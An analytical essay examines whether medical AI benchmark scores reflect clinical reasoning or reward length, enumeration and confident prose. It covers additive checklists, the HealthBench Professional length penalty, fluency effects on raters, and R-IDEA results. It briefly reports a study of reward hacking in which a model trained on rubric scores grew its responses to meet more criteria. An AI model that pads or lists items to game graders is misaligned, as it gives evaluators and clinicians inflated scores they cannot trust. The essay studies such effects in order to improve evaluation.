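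In some cases, length explains little of the difference in ratings. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, clinicians rated a chatbot's answers 4.37 out of 5 on average and clinician-written answers 3.58. An earlier version of the study, *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), found no significant relationship between word count and these ratings. An extra 100 words in a chatbot answer was associated with a change of between −0.06 and +0.21 points. Even at the upper end of that range, the chatbot's answers would have to be several hundred words longer than the clinicians' for length to explain the whole gap.

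AI judges also favour longer answers in medical rankings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges' preference for length more directly by adding words that contributed nothing. In one set of pairs, the longer answer added only filler. In another, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one. Three of the judges tended to prefer the answers with filler, but they also chose the complete answer over the cut-off one 88% to 100% of the time. AI judges can therefore favour length and still recognise missing content, and the same may be true of physicians.

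Physicians don't seem to value every extra word, at least when they can remove it. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised AI-drafted answers to patients' questions and cut the average length by about a quarter, from 356 characters to 264. The drafts were already far shorter than the answers in MedArena.

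## Do scoring checklists reward answers that list more?

A checklist can favour long answers even when the rater doesn't care about length. Many checklists are additive, meaning that each item earns points if it appears in the answer and nothing loses points. A writer who isn't sure whether a test is necessary therefore can't lower the score by including it, and might raise it.

### A focused answer and a 30-item answer

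Suppose examiners ask what doctors should do next for the invented patient with the swollen calf. Their scoring key, also invented, gives one point for each of ten actions: oxygen, a CT scan of the lung arteries, an anticoagulant, asking her surgeons whether she can safely take one, a heart tracing, a blood count, kidney tests, a troponin test for heart strain, a leg ultrasound if the scan is delayed, and close monitoring.

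A focused answer lists six actions, all on the scoring key, while a long answer lists 30, nine of them on the key. The other 21 include thyroid tests, tumour markers and a D-dimer, a clot test whose result is often raised after surgery. The long answer leaves out the question to the surgeons, although whether the patient has a serious bleed could depend on it.

| Scoring rule | Focused answer | Long answer |
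|---|---|---|
| One point per action on the key | 60% | 90% |
| Same, minus 0.1 for each action not on the key | 60% | 69% |
| Same, minus 0.25 for each action not on the key | 60% | 37.5% |

The order flips once the deduction exceeds a seventh of a point, because the long answer has three more correct actions and 21 unneeded ones. A deduction also changes how a writer should decide what to include. If an action has probability p of being on the key, and a wrong guess costs c points, then:

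> average gain from adding the action = p − c × (1 − p)

If a checklist doesn't deduct points for tests that fail to match, it is worth listing any test that might match. A deduction of 0.25 makes a test worth listing only if its chance of matching is above 20%, so the writer has to judge which tests the patient needs.

### The criticism of the management cases

In May 2026, a critic who posts as allenlimd applied this argument to the *Science* paper by Brodeur and colleagues. The critique, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, appeared on Substack and as an eLetter, a reader's comment on the journal's website. It mainly addresses the paper's five management cases, in which o1-preview scored a median of 89% and physicians with conventional resources scored a median of 34%.

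One question in these cases is about how to investigate a patient's unintended weight loss. According to allenlimd, it offers 19 points across 22 items, with no deductions for needless or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as screening for food insecurity. A question about antibiotics is stricter only in that clinically wrong choices earn zero.

The scoring key may also be more exhaustive than any answer a physician would normally write, since 25 experts contributed to the cases and their scoring. Goh and colleagues published the original trial in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. In the preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, physicians averaged 690 seconds per case with conventional resources and 802 with GPT-4. A physician with 12 minutes for several questions is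 unlikely to type out 22 items for one of them, even if most are familiar.

Goh and colleagues included an analysis adjusted for character count in their supplement. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with physicians using a statistical model that accounts for case difficulty and repeated attempts, but not for length. In their 2024 preprint, they acknowledged that o1-preview "tends towards verbosity" and that this could have raised its scores. They dropped this point from the limitations in the *Science* version.

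### More than 30 tests for a patient with Crohn disease

The eLetter's most striking example is o1-preview's test plan for a patient who turned out to have Crohn disease, an inflammatory bowel disease. The plan, which the preprint reproduces, has 34 entries under eight headings. Thirty are tests or pairs of tests, and four are specialist consultations. It includes a test for leptospirosis and lists complement levels, an immune test, twice. The plan still scored 1, or "helpful", on a scale from 0 to 2.

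However, the physicians scored this plan by comparing it with what the patient's own doctors had done, not by using an additive checklist. A 1 means that the tests would have helped, or would have led to the diagnosis by another route. The patient's doctors began with CT enterography, a scan of the small bowel, while o1-preview suggested the MRI equivalent and a colonoscopy with biopsies. A 1 therefore seems right under the scale's definition. As allenlimd points out, the physicians could not deduct points for extra tests, but the eLetter also counts a bone marrow biopsy as excessive without mentioning that o1-preview suggested it only "if indicated".

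A long list does not always earn points. For another patient in the same table, the decisive test was a blood ammonia level. The model listed 20 other tests, including bone marrow and skin biopsies, and scored 0. When the score depends on one or two decisive tests, a long list helps only if it contains them, but on a 22-item additive key, each extra entry has its own chance of earning a point. The Crohn plan is a fair example of scoring without deductions, but it is weak evidence about the 89%.

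The eLetter makes a similar criticism of the Bond score, which gives full credit for the right diagnosis anywhere on a list of any length. In 101 published cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was correct 66.3% of the time, and its first ten included the correct one 81.2% of the time. The longer list added about 15 percentage points, but Brodeur and colleagues report that the model beat the physician baseline on both measures, so list length can't explain its whole lead.

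### Testing the argument against the other scores

If additive checklists simply favour language models, GPT-4 should also have done well on the management cases. The landmark diagnostic cases are a useful comparison because their format limits how much an answer can list. Each answer had to give three diagnoses, three factors for or against each, one final diagnosis and three next steps. The table gives median scores from Brodeur and colleagues, who took all the results except those for o1-preview from earlier trials.

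| Who answered | Management cases (no cap) | Landmark cases (capped) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 92% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 34% | 74% |

GPT-4 scored only eight points above the unaided physicians on the management cases, so being a language model with room to write was not enough to produce a large advantage. Physicians who could borrow from GPT-4's answers also gained little.

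o1-preview may still have listed far more than GPT-4 did. The two models were five points apart on the landmark cases, where listing was capped, and 47 points apart on the management cases, where it was not, as we would expect if longer lists were o1-preview's main advantage. But GPT-4 was within eight points of the maximum on the landmark cases, so a large difference in ability could not have shown up there. Management may also be harder than diagnosis for an older model. Finally, physicians in the original trial scored GPT-4, while Brodeur's team scored o1-preview. If Brodeur's team was more lenient, that would account for some of the 47 points.

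In the eLetter, allenlimd argues that the AI's advantage was small or absent where the scoring measured focused judgement, and largest on the additive management checklist. One example is the landmark cases, where the difference between o1-preview and physicians with conventional resources was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). But the estimated difference was 20.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. There were only six cases, and o1-preview answered each once. This result is too imprecise to show that the advantage was small or absent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the original trial of the landmark cases, GPT-4 alone scored significantly higher than physicians with conventional resources, by 16 points (p = 0.03).

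o1-preview also had less room to outscore physicians on the landmark cases than on the management cases. Physicians with conventional resources scored 74% on the landmark cases, so the largest possible lead was 26 points, and o1-preview led by 23. On the management cases, it led by 55 points out of a possible 66.

> landmark cases: 23 / 26 = 88% of the available lead
>
> management cases: 55 / 66 = 83% of the available lead

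These figures are rough because they compare medians, but on this measure the model did about equally well with and without the cap. The cap stops a model from filling extra slots, but it doesn't make a physician fill all the slots allowed. Physicians in the landmark trial had an hour for up to six cases, and any factor they left blank earned no points.

The eLetter also cites the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, on which o1-preview did not significantly outperform physicians. That measure is a kind of additive checklist, with no deduction for extra diagnoses. If listing more explained most of the model's success, it should have helped here too. This is only modest evidence against the argument, because a median of 92% left little room for a lead. In the emergency department experiment, o1 also led at triage with every list capped at five diagnoses.

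The additive checklist probably inflated the 55-point gap in management scores, but the published results don't show by how much. Graders could estimate the effect by rescoring the same answers with a deduction for unnecessary items, or by scoring only the first ten items in each answer.

### The length penalty in HealthBench Professional

OpenAI tried to deal with the problem in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of 525 tasks based on clinicians' conversations with AI. About half the tasks are consultations about diagnosis, management or treatment. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, physicians wrote the criteria for each task, but a language model, GPT-5.4, decides whether a response meets them. The scores are therefore not physicians' ratings, so a physician's taste can't give long responses an advantage, though a bias in the grading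 model could.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe or harmful content. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the calculation for the original HealthBench, which uses the same range:

> raw score = 100 × (total points for all criteria met) / (maximum possible positive points)

Negative criteria penalize only the mistakes that rubric writers anticipated. An answer loses no points for a needless thyroid test unless a criterion penalizes it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on rubric scores and found that its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present. Length had almost no relationship with the criteria that required something to be absent, so these did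 little to limit it. The data are correlational, and the model may have learned to include more useful content at the same time.

HealthBench Professional therefore also charges for length beyond 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words:

> adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

A 4,000-character response with a raw score of 60 would score 54.1 after the length penalty. When OpenAI raised GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium, the model's responses grew by about 1,300 characters and its raw score rose by 3.9 points. For responses already over 2,000 characters, the penalty for another 1,300 is 3.8 points, which cancels almost the entire gain.

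Some developers publish scores without the adjustment. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model from the company NAVER and reports an unadjusted score of 59.18 on HealthBench Professional when the model reasons before answering. This score is not comparable with adjusted ones published elsewhere. If the model's responses averaged 5,500 characters, for example, the adjustment would lower the score by about 10 points.

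*MeditronFO* (2026) applied the same adjustment to the original HealthBench to measure the effect of extra medical training on several open models. The adjustment reduced Apertus-70B's improvement from 10.0 points to 4.6, because the model's average response had grown from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. Some of the 5.4 points removed may have been real improvement, though, since the adjustment's rate comes from a different model, benchmark and grader.

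### What a length penalty can wrongly punish

Like the length term in style control, the penalty does not distinguish useful text from padding. It cancels the 3.9 points that GPT-5.4 gained, whether they came from repetition that raised the grading model's scores or from warnings and alternatives that the physicians who wrote the criteria wanted to see.

A length penalty can also fall more heavily on reasoning than on listing. The 30 actions in the invented example would take up about 750 characters as a bare list, so they would incur no penalty. Adding a short reason for each could easily push the answer past 2,000 characters. A long diagnostic explanation would then lose points for the sentences that let a reader check the inference, but not for listing needless tests.

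Even above 2,000 characters, the penalty does little to discourage listing. If a task has 30 possible points, meeting a 5-point criterion adds 16.7 to the score, while writing another 100 characters subtracts 0.29. A guess of that length raises the score on average if it has even a 2% chance of meeting the criterion, compared with the 20% needed under the quarter-point deduction in the earlier example.

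*MDIA* describes a similar adaptation to the penalty. Its system was instructed to cut filler, preambles and headings for single sentences, but never drug doses, time windows, warning signs or candidate diagnoses. The average response shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which would lower the average penalty from about 7.0 to 2.3 points. These instructions are sensible for a busy reader, but they would not shorten an over-long differential because they keep every candidate diagnosis.

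A fixed threshold also treats simple and complicated cases alike. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* sets a separate reference length for each of its two kinds of open-ended task. For standardised scenarios it is 1,151 characters, the median length of the default responses from all ten models tested. This is fairer to long cases, but it bases the standard on how much models usually write, which may not match what clinicians need.

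That benchmark adds points to responses shorter than the reference length, so it could reward an answer for leaving out something important. It partly prevents this by keeping any response with a safety-critical error at zero, however short. The *MeditronFO* adjustment has no such rule. It raised the score of the smaller Apertus-8B, which averaged 1,644 characters per response, from 26.0 to 27.0 only because its responses were short.

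## Do polished, confident or hedged explanations persuade physicians when the content is wrong?

Good writing could make physicians believe a wrong diagnosis or miss weak reasoning, which would be more serious than earning checklist points without convincing anyone. Psychologists have found that style affects how readers and audiences judge content. The experiments with physicians are more reassuring, but they compared kinds of explanation without varying the quality of the prose, and most measured physicians' diagnoses, not the scores they gave.

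### Why a readable claim can seem truer

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in clearly visible colours, such as blue and red, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones at chance level. One explanation is that people mistake ease of reading for familiarity, and take familiarity as a sign of truth because familiar claims are often true.

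The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and readers can unlearn it. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained people to associate easy reading with falsehood, and found the usual effect easier to reverse for colour contrast than for repeated statements. Physicians who have often caught chatbots in fluent mistakes might also come to distrust fluent text. They can also compare an explanation with the patient's findings, which gives them much more evidence than the students had.

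Professionals can enjoy a presentation with almost no content. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture as "Dr. Fox", an expert with an impressive invented biography. As Armstrong describes in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980), the actor spoke on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" to 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. The lecture mixed double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, but judging by their questionnaires, the listeners found it clear and stimulating.

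The questionnaire asked about satisfaction and did not test learning, so it could not show that the audience wrongly believed they had learned. One of the original researchers made this criticism a year later. In *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, Ware and Williams (1974) showed 207 students one of six videotaped lectures by the same actor. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, with either lively or flat delivery. The students then rated the lecture and took a 26-question test.

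| Delivery | Teaching points | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Students rated the lecture with the most content 14.3 points higher than the one with the least when the delivery was flat, but only 4.1 points higher when it was lively, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant. With about 35 students per group, the true gap for lively lectures could have been as large as 10 points, so a lively delivery may have weakened the effect of content on ratings without removing it. Students also learned more from the lively lectures, so they had some reason to rate them higher.

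The original name for the Dr. Fox effect, *educational seduction*, may also overstate what happened. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) reports that several new groups of students watched the original video and all rated it well, but did not believe they had learned anything. People can therefore rate a presentation highly because they liked it, even if it did not fool them.

Easier prose doesn't always earn higher ratings, either. Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers in easier prose, keeping the content the same, and asked 32 management professors to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The original versions averaged 4.1 and the easier ones 3.3. He also wrote harder versions for two of the papers, which scored slightly below the originals. The professors may have preferred prose that sounded like their own journals. If physicians do the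 same, the best style for a diagnostic explanation may be that of a good consultant's note, even if it isn't the easiest to read.

### Wrong advice about skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested whether explanations lead people to accept wrong diagnoses. In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI model was right about ten of the images and wrong about two. Each participant saw the model's answers in one of four formats, including a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. The table shows how the advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

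| What the participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the bare answer, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, it helps laypeople overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The explanations rarely mentioned features that weren't there, but they often cited warning signs, such as an irregular shape, that were only partly present or hard to see.

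In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians gave up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. Wrong advice barely changed the accuracy of their first diagnosis in any format, and Xu and colleagues concluded that expertise had protected them. But only 11.5% of the physicians' first diagnoses were correct without AI. If a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, the advice has persuaded them but accuracy stays the same. There were about 38 physicians per format, and each saw two or three wrong suggestions, so wrong advice could have changed at most about 11 correct answers in each format.

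The physicians were also slow to accept correct advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but only 33% of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct after they saw its answers. They therefore ranked the AI's correct answer first at most 42% of the time it gave one. Counting their second and third choices, their accuracy rose from 16% to about 60%, so many of them added the AI's suggestion lower down. Their resistance to wrong advice may reflect a reluctance to change their first choice as much as an ability to spot errors. Measuring how often they listed the AI's wrong diagnosis at any rank would be a better test.

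Half the participants saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI did. With written explanations, showing the AI's answer first increased the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any format. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu called this "particularly strong deference".

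The evidence for an increase in deference is thin. Each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to three or four people. The definition of deference also includes physicians who ignore the AI but find the cases difficult. Someone with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still have about a 74% chance of getting every wrong-advice case wrong. The same problem affects a comparison with 320 medical students, who were classed as deferential more often than the physicians on the same task. Final accuracy was about the same whether physicians saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis.

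The order of steps could still affect grading, because a rater who reads an AI's explanation before thinking about the case is in much the same position as the physicians who saw the AI first. McDuff and colleagues reduced this risk by having raters write their own differential before grading the model's.

The experiment also can't show whether written explanations helped or hindered the physicians compared with the prediction alone. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with only the AI's prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the written explanation, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero (−20.7 to 4.4 points). The written explanations raised the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy from 0.08 without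 AI to 0.49.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

A 2026 experiment gave a more favourable result for written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's output as a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2).

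| GPT-4's output | Its top diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists' agreement when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column, which bears most directly on persuasion, shows that radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses equally often in both formats. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and the brief answers 63, so a longer, more complete argument for a wrong diagnosis apparently did not persuade more radiologists. However, the brief answers sometimes mentioned supporting findings too, so the study compared more reasoning with less, rather than with none.

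Part of the 12.2-point gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two AI groups. They found no significant advantage in cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, but all the AI groups got about 90% or more of those cases right, which left little room for a difference.

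Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step format helped radiologists check the AI's reasoning, but one result makes this less certain. When the AI's diagnosis was right, radiologists shown this format agreed with it 94.0% of the time if the explanation contained errors and 90.8% of the time if it did not. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves, but the result gives no sign that flawed reasoning made them less likely to agree.

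The 80% agreement with wrong answers in the ranked-list group is also hard to interpret. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and radiologists are more likely to make some mistakes on their own. The agreement rate includes cases where a radiologist would have given the same wrong answer without AI. The answers of the group without AI could show how common these cases were.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that step-by-step text makes a model look like a competent thinker and so encourages people to defer to it. The paper recommends against asking models to give users reasons for their answers, partly because the displayed steps may not match how the model reached its conclusion. It did not test this argument in an experiment. The radiology result suggests that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't accurately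 describe how the model reached its answer. If a model cites a clear chest X-ray as evidence against pneumonia, a physician can check the X-ray even if the model reached its conclusion some other way.

Physicians' experience may not affect how much they benefit from AI explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with an AI's predictions and explanations than with its predictions alone. Among the 61 included in the analysis of experience, this gain had almost no correlation with experience (−0.08).

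### Agreeing with an explanation and scoring it highly

A physician can score an explanation highly without acting on it. In the invented case, a rater might give the explanation that put pneumonia first a 10 on R-IDEA and still order a scan for embolism. Another might mark the shorthand note down for its style but follow its advice. Studies of diagnostic decisions are therefore only indirect evidence about scores. Similarly, the X-ray experiments by Gaube and colleagues showed that ratings were a poor guide to reliance.

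The radiologists found the three formats similarly helpful, although their accuracy with each was quite different. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experienced physicians gave AI explanations reasonably good marks for plausibility, comprehensibility and completeness, but were reluctant to use them to justify a decision to colleagues. They wanted explanations more specific to the case and more information about how reliable the AI was.

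*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in an AI system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. This is a benefit if the system is right, but it gives little indication of whether the same dermatologists would have given a badly reasoned explanation a low score.

A study of thyroid ultrasound offers more direct evidence about ratings because radiologists scored the reasoning itself. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify the cancer risk of thyroid nodules from written descriptions. Three radiologists, with one, five and ten years' experience, then rated a sample of the models' explanations for "authenticity", meaning how clinically plausible and realistic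 the reasoning seemed. The maximum score was 5.

| Model | Median words | Correct risk scores | Median rating: 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 3,376 | 96% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336 | 90% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 144 | 92% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 315 | 52% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The least experienced radiologist rated Grok-3's reasoning significantly higher than the other two did, and the one with five years' experience rated it lowest. Length and apparent thoroughness may impress junior physicians more, but with only one radiologist at each level, the difference could just as well be personal taste. The three radiologists' median ratings were similar for each of the other models, although they agreed less about individual explanations by o3.

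All three radiologists gave both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 a median rating of 3, although o3 calculated the risk score correctly 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 52%. Zhang and colleagues note that o3 often left out intermediate steps, so the raters may have marked it down for not showing its reasoning. Grok-3 was the most accurate model on this task, so its high ratings may have been deserved.

### Four kinds of hedging

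Confident prose could persuade a rater by leaving out doubt. Hedging might do the reverse, but the word covers several quite different things. For the woman with the swollen calf, a model could write any of these:

| Kind of hedging | Example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "Pulmonary embolism, about 75%; pneumonia, about 10%." | How strongly the writer favours each diagnosis |
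| Vague qualifier | "This could possibly be a pulmonary embolism." | That the writer has some doubt, but not how much |
| Blanket disclaimer | "This is not medical advice. Please consult a doctor." | Nothing about this patient |
| Extra alternatives | "Also consider pericarditis, heart failure and a rib fracture." | Which other conditions the writer has in mind |

A stated probability is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given a 75% probability are right about 75% of the time. A rater can't tell this from one explanation, because even a perfectly calibrated writer will sometimes give 75% to a wrong diagnosis, and a careless writer will sometimes be right. The rater can only judge whether the number seems reasonable given the findings.

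Scoring instruments differ in which kinds of hedging earn credit. On R-IDEA, a note containing "could be embolism or could be pneumonia" may lose a point for not choosing between them, and alternatives beyond the first earn nothing. Extra alternatives can raise a Bond score but cannot lower it. The rubric by Jiang and colleagues gives little credit for a stock disclaimer.

Hedging could help or hurt an explanation in Likert ratings and pairwise comparisons. A hedged explanation may sound less competent or leave a busy physician without a clear recommendation, but it may also seem safer, more honest and more complete. The MOOVE clinicians' scores for handling uncertainty don't show which effect is stronger, because clinicians who liked an answer overall may have scored it higher on this measure too.

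Hedging also changes how wrong an answer is. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, makes this precise:

> penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose one writer gives pneumonia a 95% probability and another gives it 60%. If the patient has an embolism instead, the penalties are 0.90 and 0.36. If she has pneumonia, they are 0.0025 and 0.16. The cautious writer deserves a better score in the first case and a worse one in the second. A rater who doesn't know the true diagnosis can't tell which case applies, and may give the more confident writer the better score in both.

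### How readers respond to assertive text

The clearest evidence that readers reward assurance comes from laypeople. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones. One hidden instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive tone, and another asked for a cautious, uncertain one. Some crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and others marked errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

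In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer in the cautious responses. The cautious responses received the lowest quality ratings, and across all responses, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers acknowledge that this could be because assertiveness makes responses seem better or because better responses seem more assertive.

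The cautious instruction was also an extreme form of hedging, because it told the model to sound defensive and unfamiliar with the topic. The refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main error analysis, but the remaining answers still sounded more like a nervous amateur than a specialist who gives a probability and a reason for doubt. A physician who dislikes such answers might still value the specialist's kind of hedging.

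A separate test in the same study suggests how a general impression can spread to judgements of fact. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some obviously irrelevant responses, written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked these as containing more factual errors, although irrelevance has no bearing on whether a statement is true. Physicians who score several criteria at once could make the same mistake.

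### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested a more informative kind of hedging in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had 301 people in the US read language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but did not show participants these probabilities.

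Participants overestimated how often the answers were right when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers then had the models write explanations at three lengths and with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations increased participants' confidence, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate, while uncertain wording reduced it.

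Matching the wording to the model's confidence was the most useful approach. Participants who saw uncertain wording for uncertain answers and confident wording for confident ones estimated accuracy better overall and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A vague qualifier or blanket disclaimer on every answer could correct general overconfidence, but it would not help readers find the mistakes because it would lower their confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

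Most of these participants lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves, so they had to rely on the explanation. A physician grading a familiar case can check the claims, so should depend less on tone. This difference between physicians and the participants may shrink for a rare disease or a case outside the physician's specialty.

No published experiment appears to have varied only the hedging in a diagnostic explanation and asked physicians to rate it. The closest evidence from physicians comes from the radiology study, in which one format was a ranked list of diagnoses. Radiologists agreed with a wrong first choice in that list more often than with wrong answers in the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. If that is right, adding alternatives could make a wrong explanation more persuasive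 even though it looks cautious.

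## Do high reasoning scores go with sound clinical inference?

Physicians may give models' diagnostic explanations high marks because the models reason well. Adam Rodman, who worked on both R-IDEA studies of language models, said that GPT-4 showed "real reasoning—maybe better reasoning than people" (quoted in Mitchell, 2024, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*).

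Alternatively, models may score high because they write what raters reward, such as a full summary, an explicit ranking, and findings for and against each diagnosis. A model could then outscore physicians without reasoning better than they do. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) conclude in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that R-IDEA measures how well a writer puts reasoning into a note, which is consistent with this explanation.

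| What to check | If good reasoning explains the scores | If rewarded writing explains the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of reasoning | High scorers make fewer | High scorers make as many, or more |
| Lists of diagnoses without prose | The model keeps its lead | The lead disappears |
| Reasons given for correct answers | Usually sound | Often flawed |
| Physicians' rankings of several models | Follow accuracy on other cases | Follow style and completeness |

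On a mixed view, the model's lead comes partly from inference and partly from writing, so it should shrink but not vanish when researchers remove the prose. Almost any result between the two extremes fits this view, so the view is informative only if researchers can estimate the size of each part.

### Higher scores and more errors

In *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), the source of the physicians' R-IDEA scores in the o1-preview comparison, Stephanie Cabral and colleagues also counted responses with incorrect reasoning. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* gives the results:

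| Writer | Median R-IDEA score | Estimated chance of scoring 8 to 10 | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 13.8% |
| Attending physicians | 9 | 76% | 12.5% |
| Residents | 8 | 56% | 2.8% |

The groups with higher scores also made more errors, which is the opposite of what the reasoning account predicts. One likely cause is that writers who explain more have more chances to be wrong. A resident who never says why pneumonia is unlikely, for example, can't give a bad reason. But for this to explain the whole gap between GPT-4 and the residents, GPT-4 would have needed to make about five times as many claims per response as they did.

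The percentages correspond to only 11 faulty responses out of 80 for GPT-4, 10 of 80 for attendings and 2 of 72 for residents. GPT-4 and the attendings differ by a single response. GPT-4 made errors significantly more often than the residents, but this evidence is weaker than 80 separate responses would suggest, because a writer who misjudged a patient at triage could repeat the mistake at all three later stages of the case. GPT-4's 11 faulty responses could therefore come from as few as three cases.

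Mitchell describes the result for diagnostic accuracy, measured by how high the correct diagnosis ranked on the list, as closer to a draw. GPT-4 therefore had no lead in diagnosis to match its lead in documentation, as the writing account predicts. However, the cases involved common problems such as headache and chest pain, so the physicians may have scored too high for GPT-4 to do much better.

Brodeur and colleagues did not report how many of o1-preview's responses to the same cases contained incorrect reasoning, so it is unclear whether its near-perfect scores came with fewer errors than GPT-4's.

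### Perfect scores with dangerous diagnoses missing

At triage, o1-preview named a median of 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians. The lower quartile was 62%, so in about five of the 18 cases the model left out more than a third of the dangerous diagnoses. Only two of its 80 responses scored below a perfect 10 on R-IDEA, so at least three triage responses must have earned a 10 despite omissions that large.

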